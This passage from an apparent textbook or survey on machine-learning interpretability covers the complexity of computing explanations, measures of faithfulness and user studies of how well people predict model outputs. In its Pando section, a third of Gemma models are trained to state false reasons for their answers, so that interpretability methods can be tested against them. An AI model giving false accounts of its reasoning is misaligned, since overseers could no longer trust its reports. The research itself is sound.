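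A few layers are enough for this, so the classes in the table don't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues therefore use parameterized complexity, which measures how computing time depends on one part of the problem, such as the number of changes allowed. They prove that finding the fewest changes is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, if the weights don't have too many digits. The proof relies on a further unproved assumption, about circuits whose gates take majority votes. It also doesn't cover smaller differences in depth, since the general theorem compares networks of 3t + 3 layers with networks of 9t + 27.

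### Rule lists are harder than trees

Ordyniak and colleagues proved that explanations are harder to compute for rule lists and unordered rule sets than for decision trees, although many people would expect rule lists to be at least as easy to explain. Finding one minimal sufficient reason for a rule list is coNP-hard, even if no rule has more than three conditions. Finding one minimal contrastive explanation is NP-hard, whereas for a tree even the smallest one can be found in polynomial time.

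The proof uses the problem of deciding whether a formula made of "and" groups joined by "or" is always true. We turn each group into a rule that predicts 1 and add a default prediction of 0. For any input that gets a 1, the minimal reason is the empty set exactly when the formula is always true. A fast method for finding minimal reasons would therefore let us decide quickly whether the formula is always true.

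This is consistent with the example of f, where we could find minimal reasons by hand from the list but not from the tree. Complexity theory measures the work against the size of the model, and lists can be far more compact than trees. In the ten-pair version of f, a polynomial-time method for the tree would first have to read all 2,047 leaves. The list for f is also an easy case because every condition tests for an advantage, so we can check a reason for an approval by setting every free feature to 0 and running the list once.

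Lists learned from data may often be easy cases too, since Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's solver reduced the reasons from such lists almost instantly.

### One decision or the whole model

In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) asked the same questions about global sufficient reasons, which must hold at every input. The table compares how hard it is to find the smallest one.

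| Smallest sufficient reason | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| for one input | NP-complete | P | Σ2-complete |
| for every input | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

The global version is easier for trees and networks, although for networks this again assumes that NP differs from Σ2. One decision can have exponentially many minimal reasons, but a model has only one minimal global reason, the set of all features that ever affect the output. A program can find this set by testing the features one by one, without searching through combinations.

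For perceptrons, the global version is harder. Suppose the points for four features are 6, 4, 2 and 1, and the pass mark is 6. The one-point feature could matter only if some combination of the other three added up to exactly 5, which is impossible because their points are all even. With hundreds of large numbers, it is hard to tell whether any combination adds up to a given total. So a linear model's individual decisions can be easy to explain even when it is hard to tell which features ever matter.

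The global reason is easy to compute for trees partly because it contains so little information. Ordyniak and colleagues' global abductive explanations are more informative because they give feature values as well as features. Finding the smallest one is hard even for trees, though the proof relies on a standard assumption of parameterized complexity. Nobody knows whether the problem is NP-hard.

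*Unifying Formal Explanations*, by Bassan and colleagues, treats all these tasks as finding a small set of features whose score reaches a threshold δ. The score can be the chance that the output stays the same or that it changes, either for one input or averaged over all inputs. Adding a feature never lowers the averaged score, so if a program drops features one at a time until removing any other would bring that score below δ, no smaller subset of the remaining features can reach δ.

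For a single applicant, adding a feature can lower the score, so this procedure may stop too early. Finding a minimal probabilistic reason for one decision is NP-hard even for trees, while the averaged version takes polynomial time. If the average covers only a fixed dataset, the averaged version takes polynomial time for any model that runs quickly, including a large neural network. But the guarantee then applies only to that dataset. An auditor would learn which features mattered on average among past applicants, and these may not include the features that decided a particular case.

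For all three model classes, it is easy to check whether a yes-or-no feature is necessary for a single decision, meaning that it is part of every sufficient reason. We change that feature alone and run the model again to see whether the decision changes.

### Many models voting together

A random forest is an ensemble, a group of models that vote on the output. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, found that checking a sufficient reason takes polynomial time for one tree or one linear model but is coNP-complete for an ensemble of either. Ensembles of many models are hard to explain even when each model has constant size. Combining neural networks into an ensemble doesn't add this kind of difficulty, because a program can quickly merge several networks into one.

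Using fewer members makes some explanations easier to compute for ensembles of trees, but not for ensembles of linear models. To check a reason for three trees with 100 leaves each, a program can go through every combination of one leaf per tree, at most a million. Ten such trees could have 10^20 combinations, so this method is practical only for small ensembles. Finding the smallest reason is still NP-hard for small ensembles, as it is for a single tree.

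Checking a reason is coNP-complete even with only two linear models. One model can test whether a total is at least some target, and the other whether it is at most that target. Both tests pass only if the total equals the target, so deciding whether any input passes both is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete.

Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are computationally preferable to many shallow ones. This is sound advice for someone who needs a program to compute guaranteed reasons. But the deeper trees could be harder to read individually, since people tend to find trees with fewer leaves easier to interpret.

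### Models that add up curves

An additive model generalises the linear model by giving each feature a curve instead of a weight. For example, ages up to 50 might add points and older ages subtract them. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that how hard such a model is to explain depends on the values its features can take. If each feature has only a few possible values, finding a smallest sufficient reason takes polynomial time, because a program can try all the values of each feature separately. If the range is very large or continuous, the task remains easy when the curves are splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. It becomes coNP-hard when neural networks compute the curves, because even finding a curve's lowest point is difficult.

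Some questions are easier to answer when features can take a continuous range of values. In the example with 6, 4, 2 and 1 points, the one-point feature never mattered because the others could not add up to 5. If the features could take fractional values, the others could reach 5.

How hard an explanation is to compute also depends on whether we explain the total score or the decision to approve. If the features are independent, the Shapley value of owning a house for the total score is the points for owning one minus the average points for that feature. In the scheme with 4 points for a house, if half of all applicants own one, this value is 4 - 2 = 2 for a homeowner. The Shapley value for the decision depends on how often each combination of features passes the threshold, so computing it is as hard as counting the combinations that pass.

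A formally hard problem can still be manageable if the model has a helpful structure. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) extends the greedy method for perceptrons to models with one small network per feature. The extended method estimates how far each feature's contribution could fall if the feature varied within a set range, only as precisely as needed to rank the features. It then finds the fewest features, counting from the top of the ranking, that are sufficient, by repeatedly halving the possibilities. With 1,000 features, this search takes about ten checks of the whole model, while an ordinary network might need exponentially many. In experiments, the method found smaller reasons in less time than earlier methods that looked only for minimal ones.

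### What the cost says about understanding

One could object that these results have little to do with whether people understand a model, and Barceló and colleagues largely agree. They don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and they acknowledge that their results concern worst cases and depend on the questions chosen.

Simple examples support the objection. If a perceptron has 10,000 features worth one point each and a pass mark of 5,000, a program can find a smallest reason for an approval almost instantly, but that reason has 5,000 conditions. The small network for f belongs to the hardest class in the table, yet anyone can work out its explanations by checking sixteen inputs.

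If P differs from NP, no program can quickly and correctly check every proposed sufficient reason for every network. A tool that is always fast must therefore restrict the networks it accepts, weaken its guarantee (for example, by considering only inputs close to the original), or sometimes be wrong. A lender that promises every applicant an instant reason for a large network's decision should be able to say which of these compromises it has chosen.

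## How can one tell whether an explanation is true to the model?

A fast tool for explaining large networks may sometimes give a wrong reason, so someone has to check its explanations against the network. Asking people whether the explanations look right is not such a check. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that people can only judge plausibility, because anyone who understood how the model worked would not need the explanation. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. For example, a judge might rely on a convincing but false account of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

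An explanation can help people do better without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users do better because they trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the system reached those answers. A test of faithfulness therefore has to involve the model. Most tests change the input, the weights or the training data, and check whether the explanation fits the result.

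### Keeping and deleting features

If an explanation picks out certain features as the important ones, we can keep only those features, or delete only those, and run the model again. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, discuss two measures of this kind and a third for feature attributions:

```
sufficiency       = s(x) - s(x with only R kept)              lower is better
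comprehensiveness = s(x) - s(x with R deleted)                higher is better
infidelity        = average of (φ·I - [s(x) - s(x - I)])²     lower is better
```

Here s is the model's score for the output we want to explain, and R is the set of features picked out. For infidelity, φ is the list of attributions and I is a change to the input. The product φ·I is the change in score that the attributions predict, so infidelity is the average squared error of those predictions.

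Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, an applicant has all four advantages, (1,1,1,1), and deleting a feature means setting it to 0. One explanation picks out her income and low debts, and the other picks out her income and house.

| Features picked out | Output if only these are kept | Sufficiency | Output if these are deleted | Comprehensiveness |
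|---|---|---|---|---|
| income, low debts | 1 | 0 (best) | 1 | 0 (worst) |
| income, house | 0 | 1 (worst) | 0 | 1 (best) |

Her income and low debts are a sufficient reason because they guarantee the approval, although her house and guarantor would also be enough without them. Her income and house are a contrastive explanation because losing both would break both pairs. Both explanations are true of the model, but each gets the best possible score on one measure and the worst on the other.

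Infidelity depends heavily on which changes we make to the input. If we delete one of her features at a time, the output never changes, so the best attribution is zero for every feature. If we delete two at a time, the best attribution is one-third for each.

Shanklin and colleagues construct a case where infidelity conflicts with both of the other measures. A model gives an input a score of 20, and deleting each of its four features alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) predicts these changes perfectly, so its infidelity is zero. But keeping only the two features with the highest attributed values reduces the score to 1, and deleting those two lowers it by 14. The other two attributions in the comparison do better on both measures, because the features interact and single deletions don't show how.

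The choice of replacement value matters too. Suppose we want to explain why the lender refused an applicant with no advantages, whose features are all 0. Replacing any of them with 0 leaves her application unchanged, so every possible explanation gets the same scores.

### Three choices behind every measure

Shanklin and colleagues show that eight published measures differ only in three choices. The first is the set of comparisons, which are the altered inputs to run the model on. The second is the assessment rule, which determines what response counts in the explanation's favour. The third is the aggregation, which combines the results into one number. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness each use a single comparison but assess it in opposite directions. Infidelity uses many comparisons and averages the squared errors.

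Shanklin and colleagues argue that these eight measures disagree because explanations often leave open what they claim about the model's behaviour. They argue that researchers share a concept of faithfulness, on which a faithful explanation makes an accurate claim about that behaviour, and they reject the view that some of the measures are inaccurate. For example, "income and low debts" could mean that these features are enough for approval, or that the approval depends on them, and we can't test the explanation until we know which is meant.

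This fits the example of (1,1,1,1), where each measure gives a correct result for a different claim. It also means a developer could choose the measure that makes a product look best. Shanklin and colleagues therefore want evaluators to justify their choice of measure by the explanation's purpose.

The same method can also score differently on different data. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested LIME, SHAP and feature ablation (which removes features and measures the change in output) on 32 datasets. The quality of the explanations seemed to depend mainly on the dataset, and more accurate models did not always have better explanations. A good score on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method will be faithful on another.

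### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of Regulation B, which sets out the rules, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues take this as a legal requirement of faithfulness. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination, since a lender that must state its reasons is less free to act on forbidden ones. They are also meant to help applicants correct errors and improve their applications.

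Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons. Their procedure compares the refused applicant with an approved reference applicant, divides the difference in score among groups of related features, and reports the groups with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues ask whether the purpose of the notices justifies the choices involved.

They favour using someone close to the approval standard as the reference, because the applicant needs to know where she fell short. One of the official examples similarly compares her with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The procedure allows this, but the bank's researchers illustrated it with a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature.

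Our lender shows that this advice may still leave a choice of reference. It refuses (1,0,0,1), who has a steady income and a guarantor but high debts and no house. Two approved applicants differ from her in only one feature, and both are as close to the standard as possible. Comparing her with (1,1,0,1) attributes the refusal entirely to her debts, while comparing her with (1,0,1,1) attributes it entirely to her lack of a house. A notice that gave only one of these reasons would be accurate but would leave out an equally good way to qualify.

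The other choice is how to divide joint effects. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments independently add 3 points, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 points each to the short history and the heavy credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the record of the applicant's credit use was wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

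Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but create another. If two factors are each enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would assign no effect to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notices supports using certain reference applicants, but does not settle how to divide joint effects.

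### Does the explanation change when the network does?

At a minimum, a faithful explanation should depend on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network. The researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so they could only memorise the training images, and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

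Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but discards negative values as it works back through the layers, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without a neural network. Such a map would outline the bird even if the network had learned nothing, though people may find the map convincing because of that outline.

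For integrated gradients, the result depended on how one compared the maps. The outline of the bird stayed visible after several stages of randomisation, and the ranking of the pixels by absolute score stayed similar. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

A method can also fail the test partly because of the images. If a picture has only one object, a good map and an edge detector will highlight much the same thing. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data. It used tasks with more than one object in each picture, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed.

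The test is useful for finding methods that ignore the model, but passing it doesn't show that a method describes the model correctly. A method that computed meaningless scores from the weights would pass, because its scores would change whenever the weights did.

### Inputs the model has never seen

Deleting features can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. If the output then changes, the deleted features may have mattered, or the model may handle such unfamiliar inputs badly. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this second effect can be. Their image classifier was 76.68% accurate on unaltered images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a uniform value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful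 information was still there.

ROAR (short for "remove and retrain") deletes the pixels that a method ranks highest, trains new networks on the altered pictures, and measures how much accuracy falls. A good ranking should cause a larger fall than a random one. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the scores from several noisy copies of each picture, did much better.

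They also tried the test on artificial data with sixteen features, only four of which were informative. One ranking put the useless features first. Without retraining, deleting features in that order quickly reduced accuracy, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all the useless features were gone.

Retraining creates a different problem, because the network we test is no longer the one we wanted to explain. The earlier model uses only whether an applicant owns a house, and homeowners are also the only applicants with guarantors. If we delete home ownership from the data and retrain, the new model can use the guarantor instead and lose no accuracy. We would conclude that home ownership was unimportant, although the original model used nothing else. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant features, and suggest deleting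 features in stages to see when accuracy drops.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR is also biased towards blurry attributions. A method can therefore do better on ROAR by spreading its scores over neighbouring pixels.

ROAR gives good evidence about which features in a dataset carry information. Deleting features without retraining is more relevant to a question about one applicant and one model, provided the altered applications could really occur.

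### What attribution scores cannot reveal

People often use attributions to predict what the model would do if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large group of methods can't be relied on for this. Its main theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate curve for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its curve were the whole model.

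An example with one feature shows why such methods fail. Suppose income runs from 0 to 10, the baseline is 0, and the applicant's income is 5. Model A's output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 0.5 at the applicant's income, and keeps rising. Model B's output rises from 0 to 0.7 at an income of 3, then falls to 0.5 at 5 and keeps falling. Completeness requires the score for income to be 0.5 in both models, even though a small raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt her under model B. The gradient at her income distinguishes the models, since it is positive in A and negative in B.

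When a model has several features, linearity allows the same construction for any one of them. For any two ways a model might respond to a feature near the applicant's value, one can construct a model that responds in each way, with the feature having the same score in both. Someone who knows only the score therefore has no guarantee of telling which way the model responds any better than by random guessing.

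The theorem has three main assumptions. The feature must be able to take a range of values near the applicant's. The baseline must include values outside that range. The class of models must be flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and quite differently elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks with ReLU units meet the last condition, but linear models don't. The theorem also doesn't cover our lender's yes-or-no features, though we have already seen that their Shapley values can mislead.

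The main theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients correctly detect whether an output responds to a sufficiently small change. Sarpong and Commey therefore overstate the theorem when they cite it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

The theorem is also about the worst case, so explanations of trained networks could be more reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets by using explanations to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether small changes to a feature would affect the output at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

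Their remedy is to run the model on the changed inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten features for a response to a 5% change. The check would give no false alarms and have at least a 90% chance of detecting a change of more than 1% in the output. The calculation assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change. An applicant who wants to know how a raise would affect the model's output needs only one extra run.

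*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that ordinary attributions, which score single features, cannot be true to some much simpler functions with just one group of correlated features. Scoring whole groups avoids that problem. For our lender, this would mean giving one score to "house and guarantor" together.

Jacovi and Goldberg would expect these failures, because an explanation leaves out information about the model and someone can nearly always find a case where it goes wrong. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular task or kind of input than ask whether it is faithful without exception. This is reasonable, but Bilodeau and colleagues found no way to know in advance whether a method would work on a given task.

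### Models with a planted rule

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training a model to follow a rule they already know. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to do this. Each copy learned a different decision tree for questions such as whether to buy a car, based on ten fields like its colour and horsepower. Each tree used between one and four of the fields. The researchers kept only models that followed their tree more than 95% of the time.

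They also trained a third of the models to give their true reasons after each answer, a third to give false reasons based on fields they did not use, and the rest only to answer. This matters because a method that examines a model's internals can seem successful when asking the model would have worked as well.

For each model, a second language model received ten example inputs with the first model's answers, plus the output of one explanation method. It wrote the rule that the first model appeared to follow, and a third language model used that rule to predict the first model's answers to the remaining 90 inputs. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with a margin of about two points either way.

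| Information besides the ten examples | No reasons taught | True reasons taught | False reasons taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| the model's own stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models' stated reasons were accurate, asking for those reasons was the best method. Otherwise, the best method was relevance patching, which is similar to the gradient method but uses different rules to pass scores back through the layers. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

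The methods differed more in how well they identified the fields in the rule. On a scale that rewards naming the right fields and penalises naming wrong ones, relevance patching scored 78.4% for models that had not been taught reasons, compared with 61.6% for the examples alone. Knowing the fields often wasn't enough to predict the answers, because the thresholds were still unknown. For trees that used four fields, only 60.8% of predictions were correct even with relevance patching.

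Zhong and colleagues also examined the scores directly in one of the three scenarios. Whether a field was in the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in scores from relevance patching, 19% for gradients, and at most about 2% for the other methods tested. One of those methods, the logit lens, reads a network's middle layers as if they were its output. Its scores depended mostly on which field was involved, whether or not the model used it.

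These results are good evidence that gradients can identify the inputs a model uses. But a simple program that assumed the rule was a tree and took a vote among trees that fitted the ten examples scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% without looking inside the models. Looking inside therefore gave only a small advantage over knowing what kind of rule to expect.

The planted tree specifies which inputs determine the output, but not how the network computes it, and Zhong and colleagues do not claim that the models store their rules as trees. Circuit tracing might have described part of a mechanism correctly without revealing the rule in a usable form. Testing whether an explanation describes the mechanism correctly requires changing something inside the network.

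### Testing scores by intervention

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested attributions for the internal features that a sparse autoencoder had found in GPT-2 Small. They first trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using those features. They used SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output. They then changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted its next-word prediction between "wonderful" and "awful".

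When the probe was a small neural network, the three methods agreed fairly well with each other, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. They agreed much less with the measured effects. SHAP and integrated gradients had a correlation of about 0.28 with the size of the effects. Correlations with the direction of the effects were slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. So an auditor can't treat agreement between attribution methods as a sign that they are right.

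The test may be somewhat unfair to the methods, because the attributions explained the probe but the interventions measured GPT-2's own behaviour. An attribution could describe the probe perfectly and still do badly if the probe and GPT-2 used the features differently. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design to find out whether the features mattered to the language model.

They also edited sentences themselves to know what caused each change in sentiment. When they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP distinguished the changed features from the others with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. The score was only 0.52 when they deleted the emotional word from a sentence. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, so none stands out. If so, there can be an important change even when no single feature appears important.

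### When the model is its own description

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone has verified it. That would include decision trees and rule lists, although there may seem to be nothing to test when the printed rules are the model. Their example is attention, a part of many language models that gives weights to the words in a text. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but later studies cast doubt on whether they were true to the model.

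Anyone who follows a complete tree correctly gets the model's output, so only the shorter explanation that a reader takes from it needs testing. The path for (1,0,1,1) includes all four features, so it gets perfect scores for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. An explanation that includes only her house and guarantor gets the same scores. The path's scores are no lower for including her high debts, even though these had no effect. The exact checks described earlier for trees and rule lists do reveal this, without relying on a sample of altered inputs.

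Whether the path is faithful also depends on what we want it to describe. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests assume that two models use the same reasoning if and only if they make the same predictions. On that assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two such models. Minimal sufficient reasons can then be faithful but paths cannot, since two trees that compute f can give this applicant different paths. A path is still an accurate record of the tests that the program ran.

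If the printed rules stand in for another model, they are a surrogate, and we have to compare the two models' outputs. The usual measure is fidelity, the share of inputs on which they agree. A single Bayesian rule list is a surrogate when a hospital makes its predictions by averaging many lists, and so is the earlier house-and-guarantor rule when a lender uses the full network for f. That rule agrees with the network on 13 of 16 applicants, a fidelity of 81%. In the other three cases, it rejects applicants whom the network approves for their income and low debts, so it is wrong about three of the seven people who would get a loan.

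## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

An explanation can be true to a model and still be useless to its reader. The tree, the rule list and the network's formulas for f are all exact, so a reader could use any of them to work out whether the lender would approve (1,0,1,1), the applicant with a steady income, high debts, a house and a guarantor. Researchers have to run experiments with people to find out how often readers would get the right answer from each.

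### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers largely judged interpretability by the principle "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in how close they come to real use.

In application-grounded evaluation, real users do a real task with the help of a model's explanations. For example, doctors might diagnose patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the results with how well the doctors do when other people write the explanations.

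In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task that often requires no expertise. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change for the output to be different. Forward simulation directly tests what Lipton called simulatability.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers measure a proxy, such as the number of leaves in a tree or a score for faithfulness, instead of testing explanations on people. This is easier, but it is most appropriate once experiments have shown that the proxy matters to people. Researchers often skip that step. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, note that most computer scientists still rely on proxies and that studies with users are comparatively rare.

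### Can people work through a tree, a linear model or a network?

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. People saw the tree as a diagram and the other two models as forms that guided them through the multiplications and additions. After each answer, they said what the model would output if one input changed slightly. The table shows the share of correct answers among the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried.

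| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Someone who guessed would get half the answers right in each of the first two columns and a quarter in the last. On changed inputs, people did no better with the network than they would have by guessing, within the margin of error. The paper describes a tiny network with a single hidden layer of three units, although its printed example has two such layers.

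The comparison favoured trees in one respect. For the changed input, people could follow a new path through the diagram, but with the other two models they saw their earlier calculations and had no blanks in which to redo them. The calculations also involved awkward weights such as -2.42. The network for f would probably have been much easier to work through, because its inputs are all 0 or 1 and its weights are all 1.

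Slack and colleagues also tested a proxy, the number of operations a program performs to get from input to output. For a tree, they counted three operations per test and two at the leaf, so the tree for f needs 14 operations for (1,0,1,1) and 8 for (1,1,1,1). People took longer as the number of operations rose, but their accuracy clearly fell only for trees.

People consistently failed on the largest networks, which needed more than about 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on one. None of the other models were that large, so the failures may have been due to size rather than the type of model. Nobody could work through a large language model by hand, since it performs billions of operations for each word. Predicting what such a model will do requires a shorter account of it, and this experiment did not test any.

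### What makes rules hard to use?

Rules are one way to shorten an explanation. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people to find out what makes rules hard to follow. They used decision sets, which are unordered sets of rules. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatments of imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked whether a given one was correct, or judged whether changing the input would affect its correctness.

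The researchers varied the length of the rules, how often conditions recurred, and how many new concepts the reader had to learn. For example, in an earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), one line defines an alien as "windy" if it is checking the news or coughing, and later rules refer to "windy" aliens.

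Extra concepts slowed people down the most, by around 20 seconds. Extra length added about 10 seconds, and repeated conditions added a few at most. To the researchers' surprise, people answered faster when the rules spelled out a concept every time than when they gave it a name. Narayanan and colleagues compare such names to labels for the units of a neural network. If that comparison holds, a label like "secured" for h2, the unit that detects a house and a guarantor, could slow down a reader who has just learned it. The label might help after practice, but the experiments did not test this.

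None of these kinds of complexity clearly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think the difficulty showed up in response times instead because they had told people to put accuracy before speed. People took longer and made more mistakes on questions about changes than on plain predictions.

The researchers wrote the rules by hand, so the results should apply to models of any size that a few rules can describe. But they kept only 367 of the 900 participants, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who are fairly comfortable with logic, and a lender's applicants may find such rules much harder.

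Rules are even harder to use when their order matters. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, trained a random forest to predict the risk of diabetes and fitted two surrogates to it, a tree with 31 nodes and a much shorter rule list. They questioned 46 graduate students who knew machine learning. The students did at least as well with the tree as with the rule list, even though the tree was larger.

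One question required participants to see that only the first three lines of the rule list mattered for patients who took arthritis medication. Only 65% got it right, compared with 91% for the corresponding question about the tree. Readers of the stroke list face the same difficulty. Lage and colleagues' longer report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), cites an earlier experiment in which people were faster and more accurate with unordered rules than with rule lists.

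Bastani and colleagues had to adapt the questions to each surrogate, so the comparison is not exact. They also checked whether the correct answers about each surrogate were true of the forest. All four of the answers they could check for the tree were true, as were three of the four for the rule list. A student could therefore understand the rule list perfectly and still be wrong about the forest. This risk would be greater with a large network, because a small tree or list is unlikely to imitate it well.

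### Do explanations of a network improve predictions?

People can often predict a model's outputs fairly well from examples alone, so an experiment should measure what the explanation adds. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, collected 2,166 predictions from 32 trained undergraduates. The students first studied 16 examples of a model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again. In a separate test, they predicted what the model would do with an edited version of an input, first without and then with an explanation of the original output.

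One model was a small network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The other was a network with two hidden layers of 50 units that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. Both were wrong on half of the selected inputs, so students could not reliably predict their outputs just by working out the true answer.

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation, including LIME's weights, rules from a method called Anchor, and prototypes, which are similar cases the model has learned to compare inputs with. Only two improvements were clear. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from a baseline of about 71%, and prototypes raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points, from about 63%. Combining several kinds of explanation brought no clear benefit.

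Even the two successes are fairly weak evidence. The paper reports twenty such comparisons, and about one would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if explanations never helped. Students also saw the examples or inputs twice, so some of the gain may have come from practice. But the margins of error were around ten points, so modest benefits could have gone undetected.

A true explanation may not help people predict a model's output, as one failure shows. The network had classified a review as positive, and Anchor explained this with a rule whose only condition was that the review contained the word "bittersweet". In the edited review, "teary" replaced "bittersweet", and the network's output changed to negative. Anchor's rule gave an approximately sufficient condition for the positive output, so it didn't tell the students what the network would do without that word. Across all the methods,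 only 7 of 13 answers about this review were correct.

The students also rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for how well they showed why the system "thought what it did". The ratings did not predict whether students would answer correctly. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between -2.9 and 5.2 points. A small relationship is possible, but a developer who only asks users to rate explanations will learn little about whether the explanations help them predict what the model will do.

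The test requires only a model's inputs and outputs, so researchers could repeat it with a large language model. The results might not be the same, because sixteen examples cover much less of what such a model can do, and an explanation of one answer may be little help in predicting the next.

### How correct does an explanation have to be?

Researchers often try to raise the faithfulness scores of their explanation methods, assuming that people will then understand the model better. Baer and colleagues tested this assumption with 200 people. Each participant saw wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Whether a line had a peak or a dip at one particular place determined its class. A heatmap highlighted where to look, but not whether to look for a peak or a dip.

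For some participants, the highlighted area exactly matched the decisive part of the line, while for others the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% overlapped. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, all participants predicted how the AI would classify 20 new lines.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

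People were clearly less accurate with heatmaps that were 70% correct than with fully correct ones, but reducing correctness further to 55% made little difference. Baer and colleagues suggest that there is a threshold below which further errors in the explanation hardly matter. A simpler reason may be that people with the 70% heatmaps were already doing little better than guessing, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

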